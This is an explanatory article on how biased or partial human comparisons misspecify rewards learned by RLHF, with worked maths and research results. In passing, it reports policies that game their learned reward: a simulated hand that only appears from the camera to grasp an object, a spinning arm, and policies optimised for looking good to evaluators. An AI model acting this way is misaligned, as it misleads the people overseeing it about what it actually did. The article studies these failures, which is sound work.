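# How errors in human comparisons of trajectories misspecify a learned reward, and whether richer feedback helps

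## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and where human error enters

Preference-based reward learning trains an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what the system should achieve. People watch two stretches of its behaviour and say which is better. An algorithm fits a numerical score, the reward, to many such answers, and the system then learns to maximise it. This is the best-known form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Developers use the method to train chatbots, and researchers also use it on robots, mostly simulated ones. When the people comparing err in a consistent direction, or the algorithm relies on a wrong assumption about how they choose, the reward scores some behaviour more highly than it should, and training pushes the system towards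 that behaviour.

### States, actions and rewards

When a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon, the state is the arrangement of the arm, spoon, food and patient's head at a given moment. The robot takes an action, here a set of motor commands, and a new state follows. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, perhaps a higher one the closer the spoon is to the mouth and a negative one when food falls. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Many algorithms discount later rewards, meaning they give them less weight. A segment is a stretch of a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is a partial return. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over thousands or millions of steps to increase the expected return.

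All this requires a reward function that expresses what people want, the intended reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to define the goal in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. People could demonstrate the task instead, but they cannot easily do so for a robot with many joints and a nonhuman shape. Nor can a person score all of the robot's behaviour, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

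"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes a method that learns a reward from a small number of human comparisons, then uses that reward to score everything else. The method uses comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In simulated robotics, comparisons were also easier to learn from than scores, even when a program supplied exact scores, probably because the size of rewards varies so much there. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. With 900, which took less than an hour to collect, it taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function existed.

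### The procedure

The person who compares is the evaluator. The procedure runs as a loop:

1. The current policy acts and produces trajectories.
2. The algorithm picks two segments and shows them to an evaluator, who prefers one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. In the 2017 experiments the clips lasted one to two seconds and an answer took three to five.
3. The algorithm fits the learned reward to all the answers so far.
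4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the learned reward, and the new behaviour supplies new segments for step 2.

It matters that comparisons are collected throughout training, because when Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the beginning, a policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely.

Fitting requires a preference model, an assumption about how an evaluator's answer depends on the reward. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the learned rewards over segment A. The model gives the probability that the evaluator prefers A to B as

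P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Only the difference between the two sums counts, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a game. The algorithm then adjusts the reward to make the evaluators' actual answers as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ [ μ log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) log P(B ≻ A) ]

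where the sum runs over all the compared pairs, and μ is 1 if the evaluator chose A, 0 for B and ½ for a tie. The recipe has lasted: *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) contains the same formula and essentially the same loop.

Suppose the robot brings the spoon to the mouth in both segments, but spills some food in segment B. The current learned reward assigns 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to the steps of A, which sum to 2.0, and 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1 to the steps of B, which sum to 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that an evaluator picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the evaluator picks A and 1.31 if the evaluator picks B. If eight of ten evaluators pick A, the average loss is 0.513. It would reach its minimum of 0.500 if the predicted probability equaled the observed share of 0.8, which requires a difference between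 the sums of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Fitting therefore pushes the two segments' sums a little further apart. In practice, a neural network computes the reward for every state and action, so adjusting it to fit one pair also changes the scores of segments in many other pairs.

Now suppose the camera angle hid the spill, B looked quicker, and eight of the ten picked B. The fitted difference is now −1.39, but the loss is still 0.500, so the loss doesn't show whether the majority was mistaken.

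Chatbot training usually applies the same formula to a shorter sequence. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the model answers one prompt, a reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The whole answer, many words long, counts as a single action. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this one-step setup is common, though developers can treat a multi-turn conversation as a longer trajectory. Choosing between two chatbot answers therefore usually means comparing two one-step segments that start from the same state.

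### Where the learned reward departs from the intended one

Some wrong answers are random errors, such as slips of the hand or lapses of attention, whose direction does not depend on what the trajectories contain. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for some of these, mostly between segments of nearly equal worth. It predicts almost none when the gap is wide, but real people make them at a fairly constant rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is a coin toss. Random errors shrink the differences in a learned reward more than they reverse them. If evaluators who would have favored A eight to two now flip a tenth of their answers at random, the expected share for A falls from 0.80 to 0.74 and the fitted difference from 1.39 to 1.05, but A stays ahead. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) proved a stronger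 guarantee for their own loss function, one that cross-entropy lacks. In the limit where their loss depends only on which segment scores higher, the best reward is the same with noisy answers as with clean ones, provided that the error rate on every pair stays below one half.

Systematic errors consistently favour some feature of the trajectories, such as speed over care, so more comparisons with the same bias make the learner more confident in the wrong reward. Adding evaluators helps if their biases differ and cancel out, but it may not. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed that in the worst case, extra sources of feedback reduce the loss from chance but not the loss from persistent deviations. They trace such deviations to subjectivity, uneven expertise, the framing of instructions and drifting standards.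 A consistent bias can also improve the result. In a 2017 experiment with the racing game Enduro, evaluators tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car, and the resulting policy outperformed one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score.

Evaluators with sound judgement can also make errors because they see too little. The standard rewards for simulated robots penalise large motor torques, which viewers can't see in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from their tasks. Partial observability also lets a policy earn reward by only appearing to succeed. In 2017, a simulated robot hand did this by seeming, from the camera's position, to grasp an object when it had not. These errors are also systematic, but they come from the limited view rather than from poor judgement, so a second camera might fix them where better instructions would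 not.

Even when evaluators answer carefully and correctly, the learned reward can be wrong because the algorithm relies on a wrong model of how they choose. The usual model assumes that an evaluator adds up the rewards in a clip and gives each moment equal weight. That assumption fails for someone who mostly remembers how the clip ended, or who judges by segment regret, meaning how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best available ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed modeling people's preferences by segment regret.

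Finally, a learner can generalise badly from correct answers. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this with three simulated robots. For each task, a program made 52,326 comparisons of trajectories using the true reward, so there was no human error. The learned rewards ordered new pairs from the same source almost perfectly, but the policies trained on those rewards mostly failed.

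| Task | New pairs ordered correctly | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded itself up and spun because the learned reward favoured fast joints, which happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the training data. The feeding robot had nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so a reward that kept rising as the spoon moved backwards fitted the comparisons about as well as one that peaked at the mouth. The robot therefore carried the spoon on towards the back of the patient's head. The fault lay in the learned reward rather than in the training of the policies, since the learned reward gave the spinning arm 45.0 and the competent one 3.4, while the true reward gave them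 −42.7 and −5.6. In a further test, Tien and colleagues left the food out of the reward model's input, though the comparisons still took it into account, and success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. Here the learner lacked information that the comparisons reflected, which is the opposite of the case in which the evaluator sees too little.

### Measuring the divergence

Policy loss is the measure closest to what people care about. Let J(π) be the expected intended return of a policy π. Then

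policy loss = J(best policy under the intended reward) − J(best policy under the learned reward)

For the spinning arm, it is −5.6 − (−42.7), or about 37, if we treat the policies found in training as the best ones. Calculating it requires a full training run and a known intended reward, which in practice limits it to simulations and games with a score.

An easier method compares the learned and true reward functions directly, using the correlation between the values they assign to the same behaviour or a distance derived from that correlation. This also requires knowing the true reward, and the result depends on whose behaviour is used. Tien and colleagues applied one such distance, EPIC, to rewards learned from simulated evaluators that made errors. These rewards were closer to the true reward than rewards learned without errors when measured on the behaviour in the training data, but further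 from it when measured on the behaviour of policies trained on them.

Most developers don't know the true reward, so they hold out some comparisons before fitting and count how often the learned reward ranks them as the evaluators did. Low agreement is a clear sign that something is wrong. *Position* (2026) covers three reward models for robots that agreed with people on only 52 to 62% of pairs of tool-use attempts, when guessing would give 50%.

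High agreement with held-out comparisons is limited evidence that a learned reward is correct. These comparisons normally come from the same kind of behaviour as those used for fitting, whereas training moves the policy to wherever the learned reward is highest. That may be behaviour no evaluator has seen, as with the spinning arm. The same problem arises with chatbots. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks test reward models on a fixed set of answers, while in training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. The held-out comparisons also come from the same evaluators, so a reward that reproduces their systematic errors agrees with them more closely than one that corrects those errors.

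Agreement also counts every misordered pair equally, although some matter far more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) works out which errors matter in a simplified one-step setting. Overrating a bad answer can ruin the policy. A wrong score for an answer that the policy hardly ever gives has a negligible effect for a while, but the initial probability that the proof allows for such answers shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Some errors help. If the best answer is worth 1 and a much more common one is worth 0.8, an accurate reward can keep the policy on the common answer for a very long time, and a reward that wrongly gives the common answer a lower score gets the policy to the best answer sooner.

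They then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's agreement score and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4, and was negative in some settings, even after they had refined the score to ignore harmless errors. This evidence is limited because another reward model served as the ground truth. Other studies found agreement more useful. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that agreement predicts well how a reward model will do at picking the best of several finished answers, but that the outcome of reinforcement learning also depends on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same base model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a similar contrast and describes reward models with similar accuracy whose policies differed considerably in quality. In four simulated control tasks in *ResponseRank* (2025), a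 method that raised agreement generally produced better policies as well. Agreement seems to predict policy quality fairly well while the policy stays close to behaviour that people have compared, but poorly once optimisation moves it away from that behaviour.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which scores from −1 to 1 how well a person's ranking of trajectories agrees with the ranking by return. If the two rankings agree on P pairs of trajectories and disagree on Q, and there are no ties, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q). The full formula, Kendall's tau-b, adjusts the denominator for ties. In the paper's example, a reward function gives a safe drive a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return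 of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and so ranks above the parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The coefficient can be computed without a known reward. In a 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between two candidate reward functions, and they picked the one that trained the better policy 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. In the 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues, participants set the weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the coefficient, and policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the five who did not see it. Neither study tested what happens when the ranking is wrong. The "expert" ranking in 2025 came from the task's own performance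 measure, and in 2026 one of the researchers compared the clips with the goal of the task in mind. Muslimani and colleagues warned in 2025 that the coefficient could mislead if the stated preferences don't match the person's real beliefs. In the driving example, an evaluator who had only seen the risky driver arrive safely might well rank that drive between the safe drive and the parked car, and the same faulty reward would then score a perfect 1.

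## Mathematical results: which errors survive unlimited data

To find out which errors more data cannot remove, theorists suppose that evaluators have compared every pair of trajectories so often that the learner knows the exact probability of each answer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what the learner can recover in that case in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They assumed that evaluators see everything and follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing trajectory A over trajectory B is the logistic function σ applied to A's return minus B's. Comparisons of whole trajectories then determine the return of every trajectory that can occur, up to one constant added to all of them, which does not affect which policy is best. Two rewards that give the same returns may still divide them differently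 among the steps, but this is also harmless while the environment stays the same.

The result depends on the exact form of the noise. Evaluators who follow the model make more mistakes when the gap between two trajectories is small, so a learner that knows the probability p of choosing A can compute the gap as log(p/(1 − p)). Noisy comparisons of this kind are more informative than perfect ones, which would reveal the order of the trajectories but not the distances between them. Skalse and colleagues add that real data are unlikely to match the assumed process perfectly.

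### A random error and a systematic error in one comparison

Suppose the true return of trajectory A exceeds that of B by 2. Evaluators who follow the model choose A with probability σ(2) = 0.88, and the learner recovers the gap of 2. Now suppose they reverse one answer in ten at random. The probability of choosing A becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 0.80. A learner that doesn't model these reversals fits a gap of 1.42, which still ranks A above B.

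Suppose instead that the evaluators never flip an answer, but unconsciously add 3 to the score of any trajectory that looks finished. If only B looks finished, they judge B better by 1 and choose A with probability σ(−1) = 0.27, so the learner fits a gap of −1. With 100 comparisons of this pair, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1.44 to −0.56. With 10,000, it narrows around the same wrong value, running from about −1.04 to −0.96.

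Random flips also do damage, because they compress large gaps more than small ones:

| True gap | Better one chosen, no flips | Better one chosen, 10% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.886 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 2.18 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.900 | 2.20 |

If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 4. With flips, the fitted gaps are 1.42 between A and B, 1.42 between B and C, and 2.05 between A and C. The third gap is smaller than the sum of the first two, so no set of returns for the three trajectories reproduces all three probabilities. If flips scaled every gap equally, the gap between A and C would be 2.83, and the learned reward would still rank all policies correctly.

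This matters when a policy has to weigh risks. For example, a gamble might end 4 above a safe option if it succeeds and 2 below it if it fails. If p is the chance of success, the gamble is worth taking when 4p > 2(1 − p), or p above 33%. With the fitted gaps, the condition becomes 2.05p > 1.42(1 − p), or p above 41%. A policy trained on the fitted reward would wrongly turn down such gambles when p is between 33% and 41%, even though that reward ranks every outcome correctly.

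### Correcting for flips when their rate is known

If evaluators flip answers at a rate ε, the learner observes the probability q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) in place of p. Solving for p gives

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the example this is (0.805 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.88, which restores the gap of 2. Real datasets seldom contain enough answers about any one pair to estimate q, so *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the loss instead. The paper deals with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model but uses a loss of the same logistic form. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints the correction in full:

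corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(answer as given) − ε × loss(answer reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

The correction works because the corrected loss, averaged over the flips, equals the loss the learner would have had with clean data. The learner receives the evaluator's unflipped answer with probability 1 − ε and its reverse with probability ε. The loss for the unflipped answer therefore has a total weight of [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1, while the two contributions from the reversed answer cancel. However, dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies random variation. The divisor is 0.2 at ε = 0.4, and at ε = 0.5 the answers contain no information.

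The correction recovers less in practice than in theory. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test in which 10 to 30% of the labels were deliberately flipped and each resulting language model was compared with one trained on clean labels, so a 50% win rate would mean the flips did no harm. Ordinary DPO won 40.7% on average. The corrected loss, supplied with the true flip rate, won 45.3%, which closes about half the gap to 50%. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to comparisons that look unreliable, won between 53.4 and 55.1%. Since that is better than training on clean labels, some of its advantage probably comes from something other than undoing the added flips.

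*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models a flip rate that depends on the pair, since people may flip some pairs more often than others. The same algebra applies if the learner knows the rate for each pair. This model also fits the evaluators who overrate finished-looking trajectories, because lowering the probability of choosing A from 0.88 to 0.27 is equivalent to flipping 80% of the answers about that pair. To undo this, the learner would have to know that such pairs have a flip rate of 80%, which it can't infer from the answers alone.

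### Why an unknown systematic error has no such correction

Let b be the amount that evaluators wrongly add to a trajectory. The probability of choosing A is then

P(A ≻ B) = σ( [R(A) + b(A)] − [R(B) + b(B)] )

Unlimited comparisons determine the sum R + b up to a constant, but not how it divides into R and b. In the example, people might care about the task and overrate finished-looking trajectories by 3, or they might actually want trajectories to look finished and value this at 3. Both explanations predict the same choice probability for every possible pair. A designer who knew b could subtract it, but would have to learn it from something other than the comparisons.

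A learner can still limit its loss if the total error is known to be small. Shi and colleagues add up how far each source's choice probabilities lie from the ideal ones over K rounds of training, and call the upper bound on this total ω. With M sources of feedback, their algorithm loses at most about √(K/M) + ω in intended return over the whole of training, up to constants and logarithms, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. A learner that ignores the deviations can lose as much as ω√K, because it keeps acting on a few misleading answers. The guarantee is useful when errors are rare or die out. But a fixed bias like the one in the example shifts the probability by 0.61 every time such a pair comes up. If that happens in every round, ω grows in proportion to K, and the guarantee no longer ensures that the loss per round shrinks.

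### Partial return and segment regret

The results so far suppose that evaluators judge by the reward collected, give or take a bias, rather than by segment regret. For a segment with states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁, the formula for the first is

partial return = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Segment regret needs two more quantities. V\*(s) is the highest expected return obtainable from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting in the best possible way afterwards. Then

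segment regret = Σ [ V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Each term is the expected return that one decision gave away. In the regret model, the probability of choosing A is σ(regret(B) − regret(A)). If chance plays no part in the environment, the sum simplifies to

segment regret = V\*(s₀) − [ partial return + V\*(sₙ) ]

so the model takes into account where a segment begins and ends as well as what happens in between.

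Suppose a robot stands five steps from its goal and each step gives a reward of −1, so V\* is −5. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret of the first is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of answers favour the first. Knox and colleagues also compare a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet with one that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, yet most people would presumably prefer its driving.

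The partial return and regret models agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and the task involves no randomness. Under the regret model, evaluators must be able to recognise good decisions, which is harder for people who don't know the task well. In a grid-world study, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did.

### When comparisons identify the best policy

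In 2022, Knox and colleagues called a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers generated by it, covering all pairs of segments of some fixed length, always lead to a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They proved that the regret model is identifiable. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. The top-ranked segments therefore show every optimal action in every state, and any reward that fits all the answers must make those same actions optimal. The proof requires only that evaluators choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly when regrets are equal, so it doesn't depend on the logistic formula. The model remains identifiable when answers are randomly flipped at a rate below one half, provided that the learner's model includes the flips.

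Partial return has no such guarantee. One failure occurs when evaluators never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action averages 0.5, so it is better. If the win is 9 instead, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. Evaluators who judge by partial return rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers can't show which action is better. Evaluators who judge by regret prefer the risky action when the win is 11, even in a clip where it lost, because it was the right decision. When the win is 9, they prefer the safe action, even to a clip where the risky action won.

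Logistic noise solves this problem for partial return in principle, but barely helps in practice. If returns enter the logistic formula unscaled, evaluators would choose safety over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,100. Distinguishing these rates would take a very large number of comparisons, and a small rate of careless mistakes would hide the difference.

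Error-free comparisons can mislead even in a deterministic environment. Suppose a robot can leave a building directly, with a penalty of 10, or by a route of two steps. If each step has a penalty of 4, the route totals 8 and is better than leaving directly. If each step has a penalty of 6, the route totals 12 and is worse. Evaluators who compare single steps rank a step on the route above the direct exit in both cases.

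Partial return also fails when episodes can end at different times, whether or not the answers contain noise. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step adds c × n to the partial return of every segment of n steps. When both segments have the same length, the additions cancel and every choice probability stays the same, but the best policy may change. The robot that receives a reward of −1 for every step does best by reaching the goal quickly. If the step reward becomes +1, the comparisons stay the same, but the robot now does best by never reaching the goal, because the episode ends there and it would receive no more reward.

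This is consistent with the positive result of Skalse and colleagues, because their comparisons include segments of different lengths, even a single step against an empty segment. Such comparisons determine the constant, but the standard procedure doesn't collect them. Designers usually avoid the problem by making all episodes the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did. Another remedy is to continue each episode after its end with steps that earn 0.

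Another failure occurs when segments are one step long, as they usually are for chatbots. The partial return is then just the immediate reward, so the answers contain no information about the discount factor, the number by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. Suppose one action earns 10 at once, while another earns 1 now and 12 on the next step. The second action is worth 1 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 if the discount factor is 0.5, which makes it worse than the first, but 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 if the factor is 0.9, which makes it better. Evaluators who judge by immediate reward prefer the first action in both cases. Skalse and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the learner already knows the discount factor.

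### Optimal advantage mistaken for reward

Most systems fit a reward by assuming that people compare segments by partial return. If people instead compare them by regret, these systems learn the optimal advantage and then use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that this happens because both preference models have the same form. Each adds up some function over the steps of a segment and puts the difference between the two segments' sums into σ. For partial return, the function is the reward. For regret, it is the optimal advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other.

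If the fit is exact, this mistake does not harm the final policy. The largest advantage in every state is 0, so no policy can collect more than 0 in total, and a policy collects 0 only by always taking optimal actions. For the robot on its way to the goal, a step forward now earns 0 and a step back earns −2. Learning may even be faster, as it was in simulations, because each reward shows at once whether the action was right. But an advantage depends on the environment as well as on what people want. If someone later blocks the robot's path, the advantages will be out of date, whereas a reward for reaching the goal would still be correct.

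Approximate fits bring back the problem of the undetermined constant. Suppose the fit adds 1.5 to every step. A step forward then earns 1.5 and a step back −0.5, so walking back and forth earns 1 per round trip, and the robot can collect reward forever by never arriving. An error in the other direction can make ending the episode too attractive. Knox and colleagues predicted that a policy avoids ending the episode if some loop has a positive total reward, and seeks an ending if every loop has a negative total. They compared treating the fitted function as a reward with taking the action with the highest fitted advantage. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, and 73 of those differences went the way they had predicted. Adding steps that earn 0 after the end of each episode reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

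They suggest that this explains why partial return works so well in practice despite describing people badly. It also makes sense of a puzzling practice in chatbot training, where developers use the learned score as if only the next answer mattered, even in long conversations. This would be short-sighted if the score were a reward, but it is correct if the score is an optimal advantage, which already includes the later consequences of an answer. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on the regret reading and applies it to the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. It measures regret against the expected result of continuing with the policy that wrote the text, whereas Knox and colleagues assume the best possible continuation. The paper reports gains on mathematics benchmarks and human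 preference data, though better performance is only indirect evidence about how people judge.

### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Every model of human choice is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model causes only a small mistake in the reward. The main theorems on this question concern demonstrations, in which the learner infers a reward from a person's own actions, and don't carry over automatically to comparisons. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the mistake in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probability for each action matches the person's, and the mistake in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

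Hong and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a very small error in the model of a person's behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any divergence above zero, there is a possible person who stays within that divergence of the model in every state, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. The squared distance exceeds half the largest value that the range of parameters allows. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the recorded actions, by adding very narrow spikes of probability there. Because actions are continuous, such narrow spikes barely affect the divergence. Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely to occur in practice.

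They also proved a reassuring bound. On average over datasets,

squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence in the states the person visits

so a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an increase in a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, a further increase must not make it more attractive again. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

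For short-sighted people, they also showed that the divergence is at most proportional to the difference between the person's discount factor and the model's. This bound can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 for the person and 0.99 for the model, it allows a divergence of up to 800.

Their experiments gave better results than the bounds guarantee. In grid worlds with short-sighted or overconfident simulated people, and in a spacecraft-landing game, small divergences led to small reward errors. They also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed model moved closer to these people's behaviour.

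Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, objected to the way Hong and colleagues measured reward error. Multiplying every reward by 100 puts the new reward function far from the original but changes no decision, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. They also objected that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward, which is usually false, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds. They used a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

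The damage also depends on which model of human choice the learner assumes. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a learner that assumes perfectly optimal demonstrators tolerates no misspecification, whereas one that assumes people usually choose better actions tolerates many kinds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms both findings and adds that the kinds of error a model tolerates depend on how one measures the difference between rewards.

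Part of the disagreement comes from how much the learner has to infer. In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, the learner inferred a single number, such as the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. Their pessimism therefore seems more relevant to a neural network that learns a reward from scratch. For comparisons, the logistic formula is similarly sensitive to small biases. A bias that raises the probability of choosing A from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the fitted gap by 0.04, but one that raises it from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the gap by 0.70.

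### Why values and biases cannot both be inferred

Without further assumptions, a learner can't infer both a person's reward and a model of how they choose from the same data, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule, rational or not, that turns a reward into behaviour. For every behaviour and every reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Suppose a person always picks the trajectory that looks finished. The person may value that look and choose well, or dislike it and reliably choose the opposite of what they want, or value nothing and follow a fixed habit. Watching the person for longer or in new situations doesn't help, because every explanation can be made to fit the new behaviour too.

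Every reward remains compatible with the evidence, so whatever policy the learner adopts, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. An explanation that treats the person as having a fixed habit and no values needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite requires only reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back, so the two are almost equally simple. A realistic account of someone's values and biases is longer than the degenerate ones because it has to spell out each bias. This part of the argument is less rigorous than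 the first, because program length depends on the programming language, and the argument holds only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense nobody has defined exactly.

People nevertheless infer each other's values all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that a learner needs such assumptions too. The Bradley-Terry model makes one such assumption, that evaluators usually choose the trajectory with the higher return. This rules out a person who always chooses the opposite of what they want, but it also counts a consistent liking for finished-looking work as part of what people value. A bias can even help a learner that models it correctly. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which a learner that knew a person's type of irrationality inferred the reward more accurately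 than it could from a perfectly rational expert.

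## Mathematical results: evaluators who see only part of what happened

Besides favoring finished-looking work, as in the earlier example, evaluators can misjudge a trajectory because they see only part of it. Someone who watches a robot through one camera, or reads a software agent's log, has to guess the rest and may judge it too favorably or too harshly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what reward function a learner infers from comparisons based on such guesses. One of its motivating examples is a chatbot that reads web pages its users don't see. Users still give the answer a thumbs up or down, and the developer may train on those ratings.

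### From observations to a learned reward

In this model, the policy sees the full state at every step, while the evaluator receives only an observation of it. A trajectory s produces a sequence of observations O(s), and different trajectories may produce the same one. From the observations o, the evaluator forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each trajectory that might lie behind them. The belief can be any probability distribution, sensible or not. If G(s) is the intended return of a trajectory, the observations are worth

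V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

to the evaluator, where the sum runs over all trajectories. The evaluator then compares two sets of observations by these expected returns:

P(o ≻ o′) = σ( V(o) − V(o′) )

The paper also multiplies the difference by a constant that represents how consistent the evaluator is. This evaluator wants the right things, averages correctly and makes only the random errors that the Bradley-Terry model allows for. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad with real people.

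The standard algorithm takes each answer as a verdict on the trajectories themselves. It goes wrong as follows:

1. Suppose observations are deterministic, so that s always looks like O(s). Evaluators then choose s over s′ with probability σ(V(O(s)) − V(O(s′))).
2. With unlimited answers, the algorithm knows this probability for every pair. It inverts σ and obtains the difference V(O(s)) − V(O(s′)).
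3. These differences determine a return for every trajectory, up to a constant. The learned return is therefore G_obs(s) = V(O(s)), the return that the evaluator expects after seeing the observations.
4. Reinforcement learning maximises the average of this learned return, J_obs(π), in place of the average intended return, J(π).

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same inversion recovers the intended return when evaluators see everything, but when they see only part of what happened, it recovers how good the behaviour looks to them. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it fits the same answers.

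Deterministic observations can still be ambiguous, as in the camera view where the robot hand only seemed to grasp an object. Step 1 relies on observations being deterministic because, if one trajectory could look different each time, the algorithm would have to fit averages of several logistic probabilities, and there might be no return function that reproduces them exactly.

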